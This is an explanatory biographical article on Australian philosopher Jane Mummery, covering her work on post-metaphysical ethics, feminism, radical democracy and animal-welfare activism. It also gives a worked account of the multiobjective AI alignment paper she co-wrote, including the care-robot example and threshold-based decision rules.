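# Jane Mummery: Australian philosopher of ethics and democracy, and co-author on AI alignment

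## Who is Jane Mummery and how was she trained?

Jane Mummery is an Australian philosopher who works on ethics, democracy and social change. She earned her doctorate at Murdoch University in Western Australia and spent most of her documented career at a regional university in Victoria. Her field is continental philosophy, a tradition of mainly German and French thinkers such as Martin Heidegger and Jacques Derrida. She has also written, alone or with co-authors, on feminism, radical democracy, activism and the treatment of animals.

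Mummery is also the fifth and last author of a journal article on AI alignment, *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018), by Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues. It deals with AI systems that have to weigh several conflicting considerations at once. AI alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human interests. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, trace the phrase to research from around 2016 on the dangers of very advanced AI, and list the 2018 article among the academic papers that adopted it soon afterwards. Researchers have since used the phrase for quite different aims, from getting a system to reliably do what its users ask to preventing a future system from seizing control.

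### Career

Jane Cordelia Mummery earned her PhD at Murdoch with the thesis *The post to come* (2001). Her supervisor was Niall Lucy, an Australian literary and cultural theorist who later wrote *A Derrida Dictionary* (2004). Her most regular co-author became Debbie Rodan, a media scholar who had finished her own Murdoch doctorate a year before Mummery. The publication list in Edith Cowan University's *Associate Professor Debbie Rodan* contains sixteen articles, chapters and conference papers by the two of them, dating from 2003 to 2021.

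By the time her first book came out in 2005, Mummery was a lecturer in philosophy at the University of Ballarat. According to the same author note, which also appears on Alibris' *Jane Mummery* page, she had by then published on Heidegger's method and ethics, the idea of a "democracy to come" in the work of Derrida, Chantal Mouffe and Richard Rorty, and how Australians talked about democracy in public. She was still a lecturer there in 2009.

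The university then merged with the Gippsland campus of Monash University and, according to the University of Ballarat's *2013 Annual Report* (2014), began operating as Federation University Australia on 1 January 2014. The two names in Mummery's biographies therefore refer to the same employer. In the biographical note to her *Radicalizing Democracy for the Twenty-first Century* (2017), she is Senior Lecturer in Philosophy at Federation University, so she was promoted between 2009 and 2017.

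Mummery's most recent post on record dates from September 2022, when a note in *Imagining New Human-Animal Futures in Australia* (Mummery and Rodan, 2022), a book on Australians and animals, listed her as Adjunct Senior Research Fellow with Federation University. An adjunct has a formal tie to a university but no regular staff position there. The note also lists her, without dates, as a former Senior Lecturer and Lecturer in Philosophy at Federation University and at Edith Cowan University in Perth. The Edith Cowan post probably came before 2005, since every other biography from 2005 onwards places her at Ballarat or Federation, but this is a guess.

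*Academic staff*, Federation University's directory for arts and education, did not list Mummery in January 2026. The directory covers lecturers, professors and teaching fellows, and nobody on it has an adjunct title, so it would probably omit an adjunct fellow. Her absence therefore does not show whether her adjunct appointment has ended or when she gave up her regular post.

### The thesis: ethics without foundations

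In her thesis, Mummery asks whether ethics is still possible for someone who has given up universal foundations. Older moral philosophy usually supplied such a foundation. Kant derived duties from reason, which he took to bind every rational being whatever its desires. Others appealed to a story in which history is heading towards a goal, such as freedom or a classless society. Mummery calls these supports "transcendental ideals" and "grand narratives". The second phrase goes back to Jean-François Lyotard, who in *The Postmodern Condition* (1979) defined the postmodern attitude as disbelief in such narratives. Many continental philosophers of the late twentieth century thought that neither could provide a foundation for ethics. People can still keep promises and shelter strangers without a theory, but it becomes unclear how they could answer someone who refuses to.

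Mummery defends what she calls post-metaphysical ethics, which does not rest on transcendental ideals or grand narratives. "Metaphysics" here has a special sense that comes from Heidegger (1889–1976). He used the word for a habit he found in Western philosophy from Plato onwards, that of explaining everything that exists by tracing it back to one ultimate ground, whether God, the thinking subject or the will. He wanted to "overcome" this habit, but he thought he could not do so by refuting it, because a refutation would replace the old theory of the ground with a better one and so continue the same project.

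Mummery concentrates on Heidegger's alternative, interpretation. In *Being and Time* (1927), he described understanding as always starting from a situation, a language and a set of assumptions that the interpreter can revise piece by piece but never step outside altogether. This kind of thinking has no final foundation and does not need one. If this is right, the loss of foundations is less of a catastrophe than it looks, because nobody's thinking ever rested on them.

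Heidegger is nevertheless an awkward starting point for an ethics, because he joined the Nazi party in 1933 and never wrote an ethics himself. In his "Letter on Humanism" (1947), he recalled a young friend asking when he would write one, and replied in effect that thinking about being was already ethics in a more original sense. Critics have often concluded that philosophy influenced by Heidegger has nothing to offer on how to live, and Mummery sets out to refute them.

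Mummery has to meet two charges, paradox and inefficacy. The first charge is that philosophers who call their work "post-metaphysical" define it by what they reject, and present it as the answer to metaphysics even though they are supposed to have given up final answers. Jürgen Habermas had made a well-known complaint of this sort in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), where he argued that radical critics of reason, including Derrida, rely on the standards of reason while discrediting them. In ethics, for example, the claim "No moral claim holds for everyone" itself sounds as if it is meant to hold for everyone.

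The charge of inefficacy is that this kind of philosophy is politically useless. People who have to decide about wages, borders or wars need criteria, and a philosopher who casts doubt on every criterion seems to leave them with none. Rorty, who had no more faith in foundations than Derrida did, made this charge bluntly in *Achieving Our Country* (1998). He allowed that talk of an infinite responsibility to other people might help some readers in their private lives, but he thought it was a nuisance in public life.

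Mummery's reply has two parts of four chapters each, followed by a coda. In the first part, she follows the "post-" through Heidegger's work and later philosophers' reworkings of it, and finds that these reach an impasse. In the second part, she finds a way out in what *The post to come* calls the "jewgreek" justice of Derrida and the American philosopher John D. Caputo.

The word "jewgreek" comes from James Joyce's *Ulysses*. Derrida quoted it at the end of "Violence and Metaphysics" (1964), his long essay on the Jewish philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. "Greek" stands for philosophy, with its concepts and general principles, and "Jew" for the biblical call to answer for the particular person in need, such as the widow, the orphan or the stranger. A jewgreek thinker keeps the concepts but lets the needs of the particular person challenge them. Caputo used the word prominently in *Demythologizing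 Heidegger* (1993), where he complained that Heidegger had told the history of thought as a Greek and German affair and left out the biblical concern with justice.

Derrida's "Force of Law" (1990) explains most clearly how such a justice is supposed to work. For Derrida, law consists of general rules that people have made and can take apart and remake. Justice is what a judge owes to the particular case, and no rule guarantees it. Each decision must both follow the rule and reinvent it, because only applying the rule is calculation and not really judgment, while ignoring it is arbitrary. Nobody can say afterwards with full confidence that the result was just. Derrida describes justice as "to come", meaning that it is a demand that is urgent now but that no existing arrangement ever satisfies. The title of Mummery's thesis echoes this phrase.

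Understood this way, justice partly removes the paradox. It works like a standing objection to any set of rules whose defenders think it complete, and is not a new foundation from which duties follow. One can raise an objection without having a complete system of one's own. A critic may still answer that "respond to the person in front of you" looks very much like a rule for everybody. Derrida's claim that justice, unlike law, cannot be deconstructed lends some support to this criticism, because something that no analysis can take apart begins to resemble the old foundations.

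The charge of inefficacy is harder to answer. A demand that no arrangement satisfies gives people a reason to reopen a decision, for instance when an asylum rule works as its drafters intended and still wrongs an applicant, but a minister cannot use it to decide how many visas to grant. Mummery maintains that her ethics withstands this charge too, but she leaves its social and political consequences mainly to the coda, where she considers some directions jewgreek justice might take. That seems a modest answer to Rorty's sort of complaint. A fuller answer, if there is one, has to come from her later work. She soon turned to politics, and her 2003 article with Rodan is about how Australians argued over democracy after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

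The thesis became her first book, *The Post to Come: An Outline of Post-Metaphysical Ethics* (2005), which Peter Lang published in 266 pages and still classes as a thesis. The argument is the same in outline. The publisher's summary gives a better idea of its range, which includes phenomenology (the close description of lived experience), deconstruction, pragmatism, recent French liberalism, and post-structuralist writing on art and theology. The summary also puts more weight on practice, presenting an ethical "Post" as important to how people act in the twenty-first century. Some later biographies, including the one that accompanies her 2017 book, mistakenly give its title as *Post-Metaphysical Ethics: An Outline of Post-Metaphysical Ethics*.

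### *Understanding Feminism*

Her next book, *Understanding Feminism* (Bowden and Mummery, 2009), is a 224-page introduction for students, with questions for discussion and revision at the back. Her co-author, Peta Bowden, was then Senior Lecturer in Philosophy at Murdoch and had earlier written on the ethics of care. Bowden and Mummery note that the word "feminism" has been used in English only since the suffrage campaigns of the 1890s, although women's struggle to change their lives is much older. Their subject is the theory that followed the "second wave", the revival of women's movements in the late 1960s.

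They organise the book by problem, whereas many introductions go school by school (liberal, Marxist, radical and so on). The six chapters cover oppression, embodiment, sexuality and desire, differences among and within women, agency, and responsibility. These topics involve some long-running disputes in feminist theory, including whether women should seek the same treatment as men or recognition of what is distinctive in their lives. Seeking the same treatment keeps men's lives as the standard, while appealing to difference can bring back the stereotypes that feminists set out to remove. The chapter on agency concerns the old problem of how to tell which of women's choices are their own if a society that holds them back also shapes what they want.

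Black, working-class and lesbian writers had objected that when feminists spoke of "women", they often meant white, middle-class and heterosexual women. If women share no single experience or nature, it is unclear on whose behalf feminists speak. In her thesis, Mummery had asked a similar question about how ethics survives the loss of a universal ground. Here, that ground is the category "woman". *Understanding Feminism* treats feminism as a movement that keeps changing in response to the practical and theoretical problems women face, so its unity comes from those problems rather than a shared essence. Bowden and Mummery use the same point to argue that feminism is not "over", because women still face these problems.

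The book is limited evidence of Mummery's own views, because it surveys other people's theories and its chapter list doesn't separate her share from Bowden's. The philosopher Alison Stone of Lancaster University praised it as exposition, for its clear and reliable introductions. Its subject does fit Mummery's wider interests. By 2017 she described her principal interest as the political and ethical movements for emancipation that draw on "post-foundational philosophy", a label that covers both the feminism and her thesis.

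## What has she written about democracy, disagreement and activism?

Mummery's main book on politics is *Radicalizing Democracy for the Twenty-first Century* (2017), an introduction to radical democracy. Radical democracy is a family of theories that treat democracy as a practice always open to challenge and extension, rather than a fixed set of institutions. A radical democrat can value elections and courts and still think that a country with both is not democratic enough, because some of the people who live with its decisions have no real say in them. Mummery had asked in her thesis how ethics could do without a final foundation, and radical democrats ask a similar question about political order.

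Mummery begins by arguing that over the last few decades people in the West have come to take democracy for granted as the political norm, and that it has become an "empty concept" in Western political discourse. The 2003 Iraq war could illustrate this. Its supporters said it would bring democracy to Iraq, while many opponents said governments had joined it against the wishes of their own voters. Both sides appealed to democracy, but this did little to settle their disagreement.

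In the first of the book's three parts, Mummery introduces the idea of democracy and the main radical theories of it. The second has one chapter each on who the radical democrat is, what community she belongs to and how she deliberates. Radical democrats tend to think people work out who they are politically during a struggle, as when factory workers came to see themselves as a working class. Liberal theorists usually start instead with individuals who already know their interests. Community is also a difficulty for radical democrats, because any "we, the people" leaves somebody out.

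The third part goes beyond the nation state, with chapters on radical cosmopolitanism and green democracy. An islander may lose her land to rising seas without a vote in the countries that burn the most coal, and animals and future generations have no vote anywhere. In *Green Democracy*, Eckersley (2020) traces the idea of green democracy to environmental theorists of the 1990s, who criticised liberal democracy for its ecological failures. Some writers of the early 1970s had concluded that only an authoritarian state could prevent ecological collapse.

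### Agreement or permanent conflict?

Radical democrats disagree with many other democratic theorists about the purpose of public deliberation, in which citizens argue in forums or media about what they should do in common. Habermas thinks its purpose is reasoned agreement. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Nobody may exclude or threaten others in such a discussion, and only the better argument should count. Real debates fall short of this standard, but citizens can use it to criticise them. For example, if a government approves a dam without hearing the people downstream, the decision is flawed by this standard even if most voters like it.

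Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, rejects the standard itself. According to Jones (2014), in *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project*, she thinks the central weakness of Habermas's theory and John Rawls's liberalism is their refusal to acknowledge conflict and pluralism. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every consensus rests on some balance of power and excludes somebody, and that calling it "rational" makes anyone who objects look unreasonable. She thinks democratic institutions should turn enemies into adversaries, who try to defeat each other but accept each other's right to fight. On this view, contestation, meaning open challenge to prevailing norms, decisions or exclusions, is a normal part of democracy rather than a sign that deliberation has failed.

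Habermas can accept that people rarely agree, because he uses agreement as a test and doesn't predict it. The main question is whether some disagreements would remain even under perfect conditions for discussion. If they would, as Mouffe believes, the test requires agreement that politics cannot produce even in principle.

Derrida's "democracy to come" is closer to Mouffe's view. Like his justice "to come", it is never fully achieved, and it leaves even democracy open to criticism. Derrida knew that this openness was risky. In *Rogues* (2003), he discusses Algeria, where the authorities halted an election in 1992 because an Islamist party was about to win it, and so suspended democracy to save it. In *Derrida's Democracy to Come*, Fritsch (2002) argues that the theory lacks a justification for its commitment to staying open to the future, and that Derrida's own view of democratic decisions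 rules out the kind Habermas would give. Mummery had written about the idea herself in *Rorty, Derrida, and the role of faith in democracy to come* (2007).

The 2017 book is mostly a guide to other people's theories, so her own position is hard to extract from it. In the chapter on deliberation, she treats the deliberative movement as a first radical response to liberal ideas, then sets out the radical critique of rationality, negotiation and consensus, three ideals that liberals and deliberative democrats share. She is more direct in her work with Rodan. In *Chewing the Communal Cud*, Mummery and Rodan (2011) take up Habermas's conditions for rational discussion but argue that deliberation need not aim strictly at consensus to be productive. In *The role of blogging in public deliberation and democracy*, Mummery and Rodan (2013) go a little further, arguing that deliberation can be worthwhile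 even when it has no tangible outcome, or when its outcomes are partial and open to revision.

The strongest objection to these ideas is that permanent contestation cannot settle anything. If citizens may reopen every decision, even when a hospital needs a budget by July, either nobody decides or the powerful decide while everyone else is still talking.

The usual reply is that a decision can settle a matter for now and still be reopened later. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, whom *Radical Political Theory and Deliberative Democracy* quotes, want citizens to reach conclusions "binding in the present on all citizens but open to challenge in the future". Gutmann and Thompson are deliberative democrats, but a radical democrat can give the same reply. Deleixhe, in *Post Marxists and Young Marxists*, points out that the post-Marxists, Mouffe's school, already expect the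 state to arbitrate conflicts. Mummery likewise presents radical forms of action as working outside formal representative institutions without necessarily replacing them. For example, once parliament has passed the hospital's budget, campaigners can start work on the next one.

This answer works well for budgets, but less well for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as going to war or letting a species die out, because the right to object later is then worth little. It also relies on majority votes in a parliament, which come from the liberal institutions that radical democrats criticise. Radical democracy then looks more like a way of correcting decisions than of making them, which is still useful but less than its name suggests.

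### Political blogs

Mummery and Rodan based their view of deliberation partly on arguments between real people. The 2011 chapter covers political blogs and letters to the editor in broadsheet newspapers. The 2013 article covers three Australian blogs: the multi-author Larvatus Prodeo and those of Andrew Bolt, a conservative commentator, and Andrew Bartlett, a former Australian Democrats senator. Scholars disagreed widely about such forums at the time. *Blogging in the mainstream* (2013), an Australian doctoral thesis, contrasts pessimists, who saw "online lynch mobs", with optimists, who hoped for digital versions of the coffee houses that Habermas had admired.

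Mummery and Rodan side cautiously with the optimists. They found that participants did not clearly reach rational agreement, but did debate issues of public concern and could take part in exchanges that help deliberation. This finding depends a good deal on their definition of deliberation. A long quarrel that changes nobody's mind looks like a failure by Habermas's standard but may pass by theirs. They have a reason for the looser standard, since most political argument ends without agreement and it would be odd to call all of it worthless. But loosening the standard also makes it harder to say which comment threads would fail it.

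### Digital activism

Rodan and Mummery (2018), in *Activism and digital culture in Australia*, return to blogs and ask whether public deliberation can achieve what activists want. They then examine organisations that seek change, including the animal welfare group Animals Australia and the campaigning organisation GetUp!. According to Vromen (2018), in *Digital campaigning and the getup effect in Australia's 2016 election*, GetUp! had gained over a million members since 2005 and raised about $8 million a year, mostly in small donations. Other chapters cover direct action and crowdfunding for social movements. Rodan and Mummery use qualitative and quantitative methods in these case studies, and argue that digital culture gives society a greater part in bringing about social change.

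Critics call this sort of activism "clicktivism" because they suspect that people click instead of doing anything. One of the book's counterexamples is #SOSBlakAustralia, an Indigenous campaign that used Twitter, Facebook and Instagram to organise a protest of 60,000 people. Vromen, Halpin and Vaughan later argued in *Crowdsourced Politics* that online petitions and small donations had become normal ways for citizens to take part in politics. Neither point shows that the campaigns work, but both make it harder to dismiss online activism as a substitute for real activism.

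### Farm animals and the law

Mummery and Rodan wrote most about Animals Australia, whose campaigners turned to the public because the law gave farm animals little protection. In *Making Change* (2016), Mummery, Rodan and Nolton describe how Australian law effectively excludes livestock, including poultry and farmed fish, from most animal protection statutes. Farm animals are legally property, and the industry codes of practice that set minimum standards for their treatment are neither compulsory nor practically enforceable.

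Going to court is difficult too. An animal cannot sue, and a person who wants to sue on its behalf must show "standing", a stake in the case that the court recognises. In a much-quoted 1980 ruling on a case the Australian Conservation Foundation brought against the federal government, the court required a "special interest" that goes beyond "a mere intellectual or emotional concern". Someone who simply thinks a farm is cruel has only that kind of concern. Litigants also risk heavy costs. The principal solicitor of a national animal law referral service that closed in 2013 said that several legal strategies were exhausted.

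Mummery and colleagues argue that laws normally follow public attitudes, so reformers need broad public support first. This is hard to win because most people eat the animals that reformers want to protect. A campaign that shocks people about the food they eat may only make them avoid the subject. But almost everyone objects to inflicting unnecessary pain on animals, and in one Queensland survey only 14% of respondents were unwilling to pay more for ethically produced animal products.

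Animals Australia launched "Make it Possible", a campaign against factory farming, in October 2012. It showed a video on prime-time television and YouTube, and its website invited visitors to pledge to refuse factory-farmed products, eat fewer animal products, give up meat or donate. In May 2013 the supermarket chain Coles agreed to sell the campaign's shopping bags. Some beef and lamb producers threatened to stop supplying Coles, and the National Farmers' Federation objected that the bags "sent all the wrong messages". Animals Australia then publicly released Coles from the deal. The dispute brought in enough donations to put the video back on television, so losing the deal may have helped the campaign more than keeping it would have.

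### What the studies found

In March 2013, Rodan and Mummery analysed the 780 comments then under the YouTube video and found that 88% supported its message and 42% mentioned personal plans, such as boycotting products or going vegan. The comments came from people who chose to respond to a campaigner's video, so they are weak evidence of what Australians in general thought.

In October 2013 Animals Australia added a page where supporters could post a "My Make it Possible Story". For *Platforms and Activism* (2014), Rodan and Mummery collected more than 2,200 of these posts by January 2014 and recorded their emotion words, photographs and recurring themes. People wrote most often of sickness, horror, disgust, anger, sadness, shock and tears. About 55% of the posts came with a photograph, usually of a companion animal. Although people were writing about pigs and hens, dogs made up 57% of the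 animals pictured and livestock only 10%.

Rodan and Mummery sorted the people who posted on the first day into three groups: 52% declared themselves advocates for animals, 35% planned to shop differently, and 13% were already vegetarian or vegan. In a later analysis, *Doing animal welfare activism everyday* (2016), they identified four overlapping ways supporters described themselves: as vegans or vegetarians, as people "shopping for change", as personal activists and as public activists.

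The posts show how supporters talk about themselves, but they are weak evidence that the campaign changed them. A significant number of the writers were already converted to its cause. The page also carried the question "How has becoming informed changed your life?", which presupposes a change, and Animals Australia offered the chance to appear in a national radio advertisement. There was no comparison group and no later check on what anyone bought or ate. Rodan and Mummery (2014) ask in *The 'Make It Possible' multimedia campaign* how online activism carries over into everyday practice, but answering that would require purchase records or repeated surveys.

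Rodan and Mummery also looked for "media spikes", bursts of activity across the group's websites and social media. The largest burst of stories, 1,065, came on the day the page opened, when Animals Australia was asking for them. Later surges on Facebook, some about live animal exports, coincided with few new stories. Judging by these figures, the invitation probably brought in more stories than the surrounding news did.

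Mummery and Rodan (2019) give the largest number in *Becoming activist*, where they write that the campaign reached nearly 12 million viewers and affected the "reported behaviour and self-understandings" of over 291,000 Australians. They don't explain in the abstract what the second figure counts, but it is probably the number of pledges on the campaign's website. The site's pledge counter stood at 208,758 in May 2014 and 283,845 in May 2016, so a figure just above 291,000 would fit. If so, the figure combines people who promised to give up meat, to eat a bit less of it, or to donate. A pledge is also only a statement of intent. Rodan and Mummery call such metrics "never definitive".

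The evidence for an effect on policy is stronger, although most of it comes from other campaigns. In May 2011 the television programme *Four Corners* broadcast an exposé of cruelty to Australian cattle in Indonesia. By the campaigners' count, over 300,000 people signed a GetUp! petition against live exports within three days. In June the government suspended the trade with Indonesia for five weeks, and in October it introduced a system for tracing exported animals and enforcing minimum standards abroad. Given the timing, the outcry very probably had some effect. But the television footage, petition, rallies and lobbying all happened at around the same time, so nobody can say how much the online campaigning contributed. Rodan and Mummery add that the new system did not prevent further cruelty.

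*Digitising kids with chooks to supercharge one online activism campaign* (Mummery and Rodan, 2019) examines a campaign that eventually achieved a more limited success. In 2014 Animals Australia invited children to ask McDonald's to stop using eggs from caged hens, and sent the company a video of their messages. Mummery and Rodan answer the charge that the campaign exploited the children by arguing that children can hold legitimate views on controversial questions, though their maturity should be taken into account.

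Campaigns like these differ greatly from Habermas's exchange of reasons because they work mainly through disgust and pity. Mummery and Rodan (2017) defend them in *Mediation for affect*. They argue that under neoliberal assumptions, animal and environmental activists have little except emotional appeals to use, and those appeals then count against them. Joss Hands, a media scholar who endorsed Rodan and Mummery's 2018 book, concluded from it that emotion and deliberation are inseparable in digital activism. Mouffe would agree that passion belongs in politics. But a sad picture can still mislead, and people need some way to check whether the farm in the video is typical.

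### Human-animal futures

Mummery's most recent known publication is *Imagining New Human-Animal Futures in Australia*, her 2022 book with Rodan. They use the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea of a "social imaginary", a society's shared, common-sense picture of how people live together, which makes some practices seem normal. Australians are vocal about caring for animals, yet their country is among the largest contributors to species loss. Mummery and Rodan trace the stories that make this seem acceptable, and the counter-stories that activists and others have begun to tell. Their examples include sheep farming, the television kangaroo Skippy, "pest" species and the Great Barrier Reef.

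Rutledge-Prior (2023), reviewing the book in *How to Win Multispecies Friends and Influence Anthropocentric People*, thought its broad picture sound but was less happy with its concepts. Mummery and Rodan define anthropocentrism as the view that only humans and human interests matter, which she says misses the many people who think animals matter somewhat, but less than humans. They also distinguish sharply between animal welfare and animal rights, a distinction she says scholars of animal rights have largely abandoned. In the last chapter, they propose communities designed for several species, where people share space with animals and learn to understand their needs. Rutledge-Prior notes that the chapter covers pets and wild animals but leaves out animals in factory farms.

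## What does the AI alignment paper she co-wrote argue?

The article Mummery wrote with Vamplew and colleagues is also about conflicts between values, but here a machine has to settle them. It is a conceptual argument with no experiment, published in March 2018, several years before AI chatbots came into wide use. Its subject is the "agent" of AI textbooks, a program that predicts the results of each available action, scores those results and takes the action with the best score.

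The argument starts from the many frameworks people have proposed for keeping such agents beneficial, all of which require the agent to balance factors that can conflict. A programmer can write these factors as utility functions, which give each outcome or action a number for how desirable it is. The usual method is to add these numbers with fixed weights, but this can prevent the agent from reaching good compromises. The conclusion is that the agent should keep the numbers separate until it chooses.

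### Frameworks with conflicting factors

The frameworks are utilitarian, duty-based, legal, military, safety-based and social, and conflicts can arise within each. A utilitarian has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. A privacy law may conflict with a law that requires people to report abuse. A military robot has to weigh the advantage of an attack against the danger to civilians, and a household robot should finish its work without breaking the furniture. Socially, people are often expected to be both honest and polite.

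The best-known duty-based framework of this kind comes from the Scottish-born philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he first listed seven duties and then reduced them to five: to keep promises, repair wrongs, return favours, do good and avoid harming others. He called them "prima facie" duties, meaning that each counts for or against an act but other duties can outweigh it. In an example that goes back to Plato's *Republic*, you have borrowed a man's gun and promised to return it, but he asks for it back while threatening to shoot his neighbour. Your promise is a reason to return the gun, but the danger is a much stronger reason to keep it.

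For Ross, the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, which sounds a lot like a sum. In one of his examples, keeping a promise to Edward would produce 100 units of good, while breaking it would produce 101 units for James. Ross thought one should keep the promise unless breaking it would do much more good. A programmer could capture this by giving promises a large weight. So Ross's duties show that an agent may need several objectives, but not that adding them up fails. Ross also denied that there is any general rule for how strong each duty is compared with the others. If he was right, no formula will fully capture his ethics, whether it adds the duties up or not.

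### From duties to numbers

In the second step, a utility function can represent a duty, but it records a moral judgment that somebody has already made and gives no reason for it. "Do not lie" easily becomes a function that scores a lie as 0 and the truth as 1. Other duties need more complex functions. Many people who believe in duties think it wrong to kill one person to stop somebody else from killing two, but an agent that only counted deaths would kill the one. To avoid this, its utility function has to score the agent's own acts, and for promises it also has to take account of the past.

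The standard rule for choosing with such a function is maximum expected utility (MEU). The agent works out the average utility of each action *a*, weighting each possible outcome *s* by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

It then takes the action with the highest result. This requires a single number for each outcome, so a designer with several objectives usually combines them by linear weighting:

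U(s) = w₁U₁(s) + w₂U₂(s) + … + wₙUₙ(s)

The weights work like prices. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine that yields several minerals. If each weight is the price of a mineral per kilo, the weighted sum is the money the mine earns, and there is no problem with adding. It is much less clear that a patient's health and freedom have prices of this kind.

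### The care robot

Vamplew and colleagues discuss a care robot that should get a patient to comply with treatment but also respect the patient's autonomy. Below are scores from 0 to 1 for three ways of handling a patient's medication. The scores are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| Option | Treatment compliance | Patient autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A: the robot insists on every dose | 1.0 | 0 |
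| B: the robot leaves it all to the patient | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C: the robot reminds and persuades, but accepts a refusal | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Many people would choose C, and it is a reasonable candidate in a technical sense because neither of the other options is at least as good on both counts. If *w* is the weight on compliance and 1 − *w* the weight on autonomy, A scores *w*, B scores 1 − 0.5*w*, and C scores 0.5 + 0.2*w*. A beats C whenever *w* is above 0.625, and B beats C whenever *w* is below about 0.714. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so C never wins. It comes closest when *w* is two thirds, where A and B both score 0.667 and C scores 0.633.

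A designer who wanted C therefore could not get it by adjusting the weights. As *w* rises past two thirds, the robot switches directly from leaving everything to the patient to insisting on every dose.

A weighted sum can't select C because of where C lies on a graph with compliance on one axis and autonomy on the other. A straight line from A to B passes through the point (0.75, 0.5), and C lies just inside it. Economists call the options that no other option beats on every count the Pareto front. C sits in a dent in that front, and a weighted sum can only find points that bulge outwards. More generally, the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) states that if the whole front curves inwards, linear weighting finds only the extreme solutions at its ends. If C's compliance were 0.76 instead of 0.7, C would lie slightly beyond the line and would win, though only for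 weights between about 0.658 and 0.676.

How much this matters in practice depends on the shape of the front, which designers often don't know in advance. In *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), an experiment on reducing bias in neural networks compared linear weighting with a method that can reach the dents. The two produced similar trade-off curves, although linear weighting needed a more extensive search. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), however, cites the same mathematical limit as a reason researchers who train language models have moved beyond weighted sums of rewards, partly towards non-linear scores meant to keep safety above a minimum.

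### Keeping the scores separate

The alternative that Vamplew and colleagues propose is multiobjective maximum expected utility (MOMEU). The agent still works out averages, but it does so for each objective and keeps the results in a list, or vector:

**EU**(a) = (EU₁(a), EU₂(a), …, EUₙ(a))

It then compares the lists by a rule that need not be a weighted sum. One such rule is thresholded lexicographic ordering, which first brings one objective up to a set level and then maximises the next. With two objectives and a threshold *T*, the agent does the following:

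1. Find the actions with the highest value of min(EU₁(a), T).
2. Among those, take the action with the highest EU₂(a).

The "min" caps a score at the threshold. Suppose autonomy comes first in the care robot's ordering, with a threshold of 0.5. Option A gets 0 and drops out. B and C both get 0.5, because B's surplus autonomy doesn't count. The robot then compares B and C on compliance, where B scores 0.5 and C scores 0.7, and chooses C.

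Vamplew and colleagues claim several other benefits for this approach, including fairness. If each person's welfare is a separate objective, the agent can follow John Rawls's "maximin" principle and choose the action that is best for whoever ends up worst off. Suppose three actions give two people (9, 2), (2, 9) and (5, 5). Under maximin, the agent chooses the equal split. It would never do so using fixed weights, because weights that protect the second person from (9, 2) also favour that person in (2, 9), where they are already far ahead.

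Safety scores can also carry over to new tasks. A robot that moves from handing out medicine to cleaning floors still shouldn't knock people over. In a weighted sum, the designer would have to rebalance the penalty for knocking someone over whenever the new task's rewards were on a larger scale, whereas a safety threshold that takes priority over those rewards can stay the same. This is more a convenience than a new ability, but designers can easily forget to rebalance a penalty.

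Thresholds also limit maximisation. Writers on AI risk often imagine a machine that uses up the world to make as many paperclips as possible. If its target is an average of a million, extra paperclips add nothing to that objective. MOMEU caps the average itself, so the machine can stop. If each outcome were capped at a million before averaging, the machine would still have a reason to keep going, since any small chance of a shortfall would pull the average below the cap. However, once the target is met, MOMEU moves to the next objective, and the last one usually has no cap.

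Finally, a system with separate scores can adapt more easily when its users change their minds. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that such a system can learn a set of strategies in advance and switch between them, while a system with one fixed score needs retraining. They add that separate scores make decisions easier to explain. If a robot breaks a vase, its owner might learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. This is more useful than learning that swerving would have lowered the robot's score by 3.451 points, because the owner can disagree with either the estimate or the priority.

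Hayes and colleagues provide some practical evidence for this too. They compare two studies of software that engages a clutch quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining the objectives and found some better strategies.

### Does the argument rule out a single score?

The care-robot example defeats linear weighting, but a single number can still pick C. Take this score:

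10 × min(autonomy, 0.5) + compliance

Option A gets 1.0, B gets 5.5 and C gets 5.7. This is an ordinary utility function, and an agent that maximises its average is following MEU. MEU does not require the utility function to be a weighted sum. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that MEU gives "insufficient support" for decisions with several objectives, but they claim too much, because their proof applies to one common way of using MEU.

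They reply that the single score only imitates the threshold rule, and that the imitation can fail. An option with autonomy 0.49 and compliance 1.0 would score 5.9, beating option C's 5.7, but the threshold rule would still select C because 0.49 is below the threshold. Multiplying autonomy by 40 instead of 10 would fix this case, but the problem would return for an option with autonomy 0.499.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) give a condition under which a single reward is not enough. Expected utility theory normally assumes "continuity", which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who would refuse even a tiny risk to a patient's life for a slightly quicker ward round violates this assumption. Without continuity, the theory needs lists of utilities that the agent compares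 in strict order of priority.

Strict priority has its own problem, though. Rawls ranked basic rights above the fair distribution of benefits, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects on Ross's behalf that a huge benefit to the worst off could surely justify a trivial violation of a right. Similarly, it seems odd for the robot to give up 0.3 of compliance to avoid losing 0.01 of autonomy, and many people would think that the single score gave the right result here.

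The other, stronger reply concerns decisions made in sequence. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and the standard methods assume that the total is the sum of the rewards at each step. A non-linear score breaks this assumption. Roijers and colleagues give an example with two objectives in which only the lower total counts. The program can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5) to what it already has. If it has (3, 3), the first option is better, because it leads to (7, 7) rather than (3, 8). If it has (5, 0), the second is better, because it leads to (5, 5) rather than (9, 4), where the lower total is 4. Because the best action depends on past rewards, a designer can keep the single score by making the program track its whole history, but this can make the problem too large to solve.

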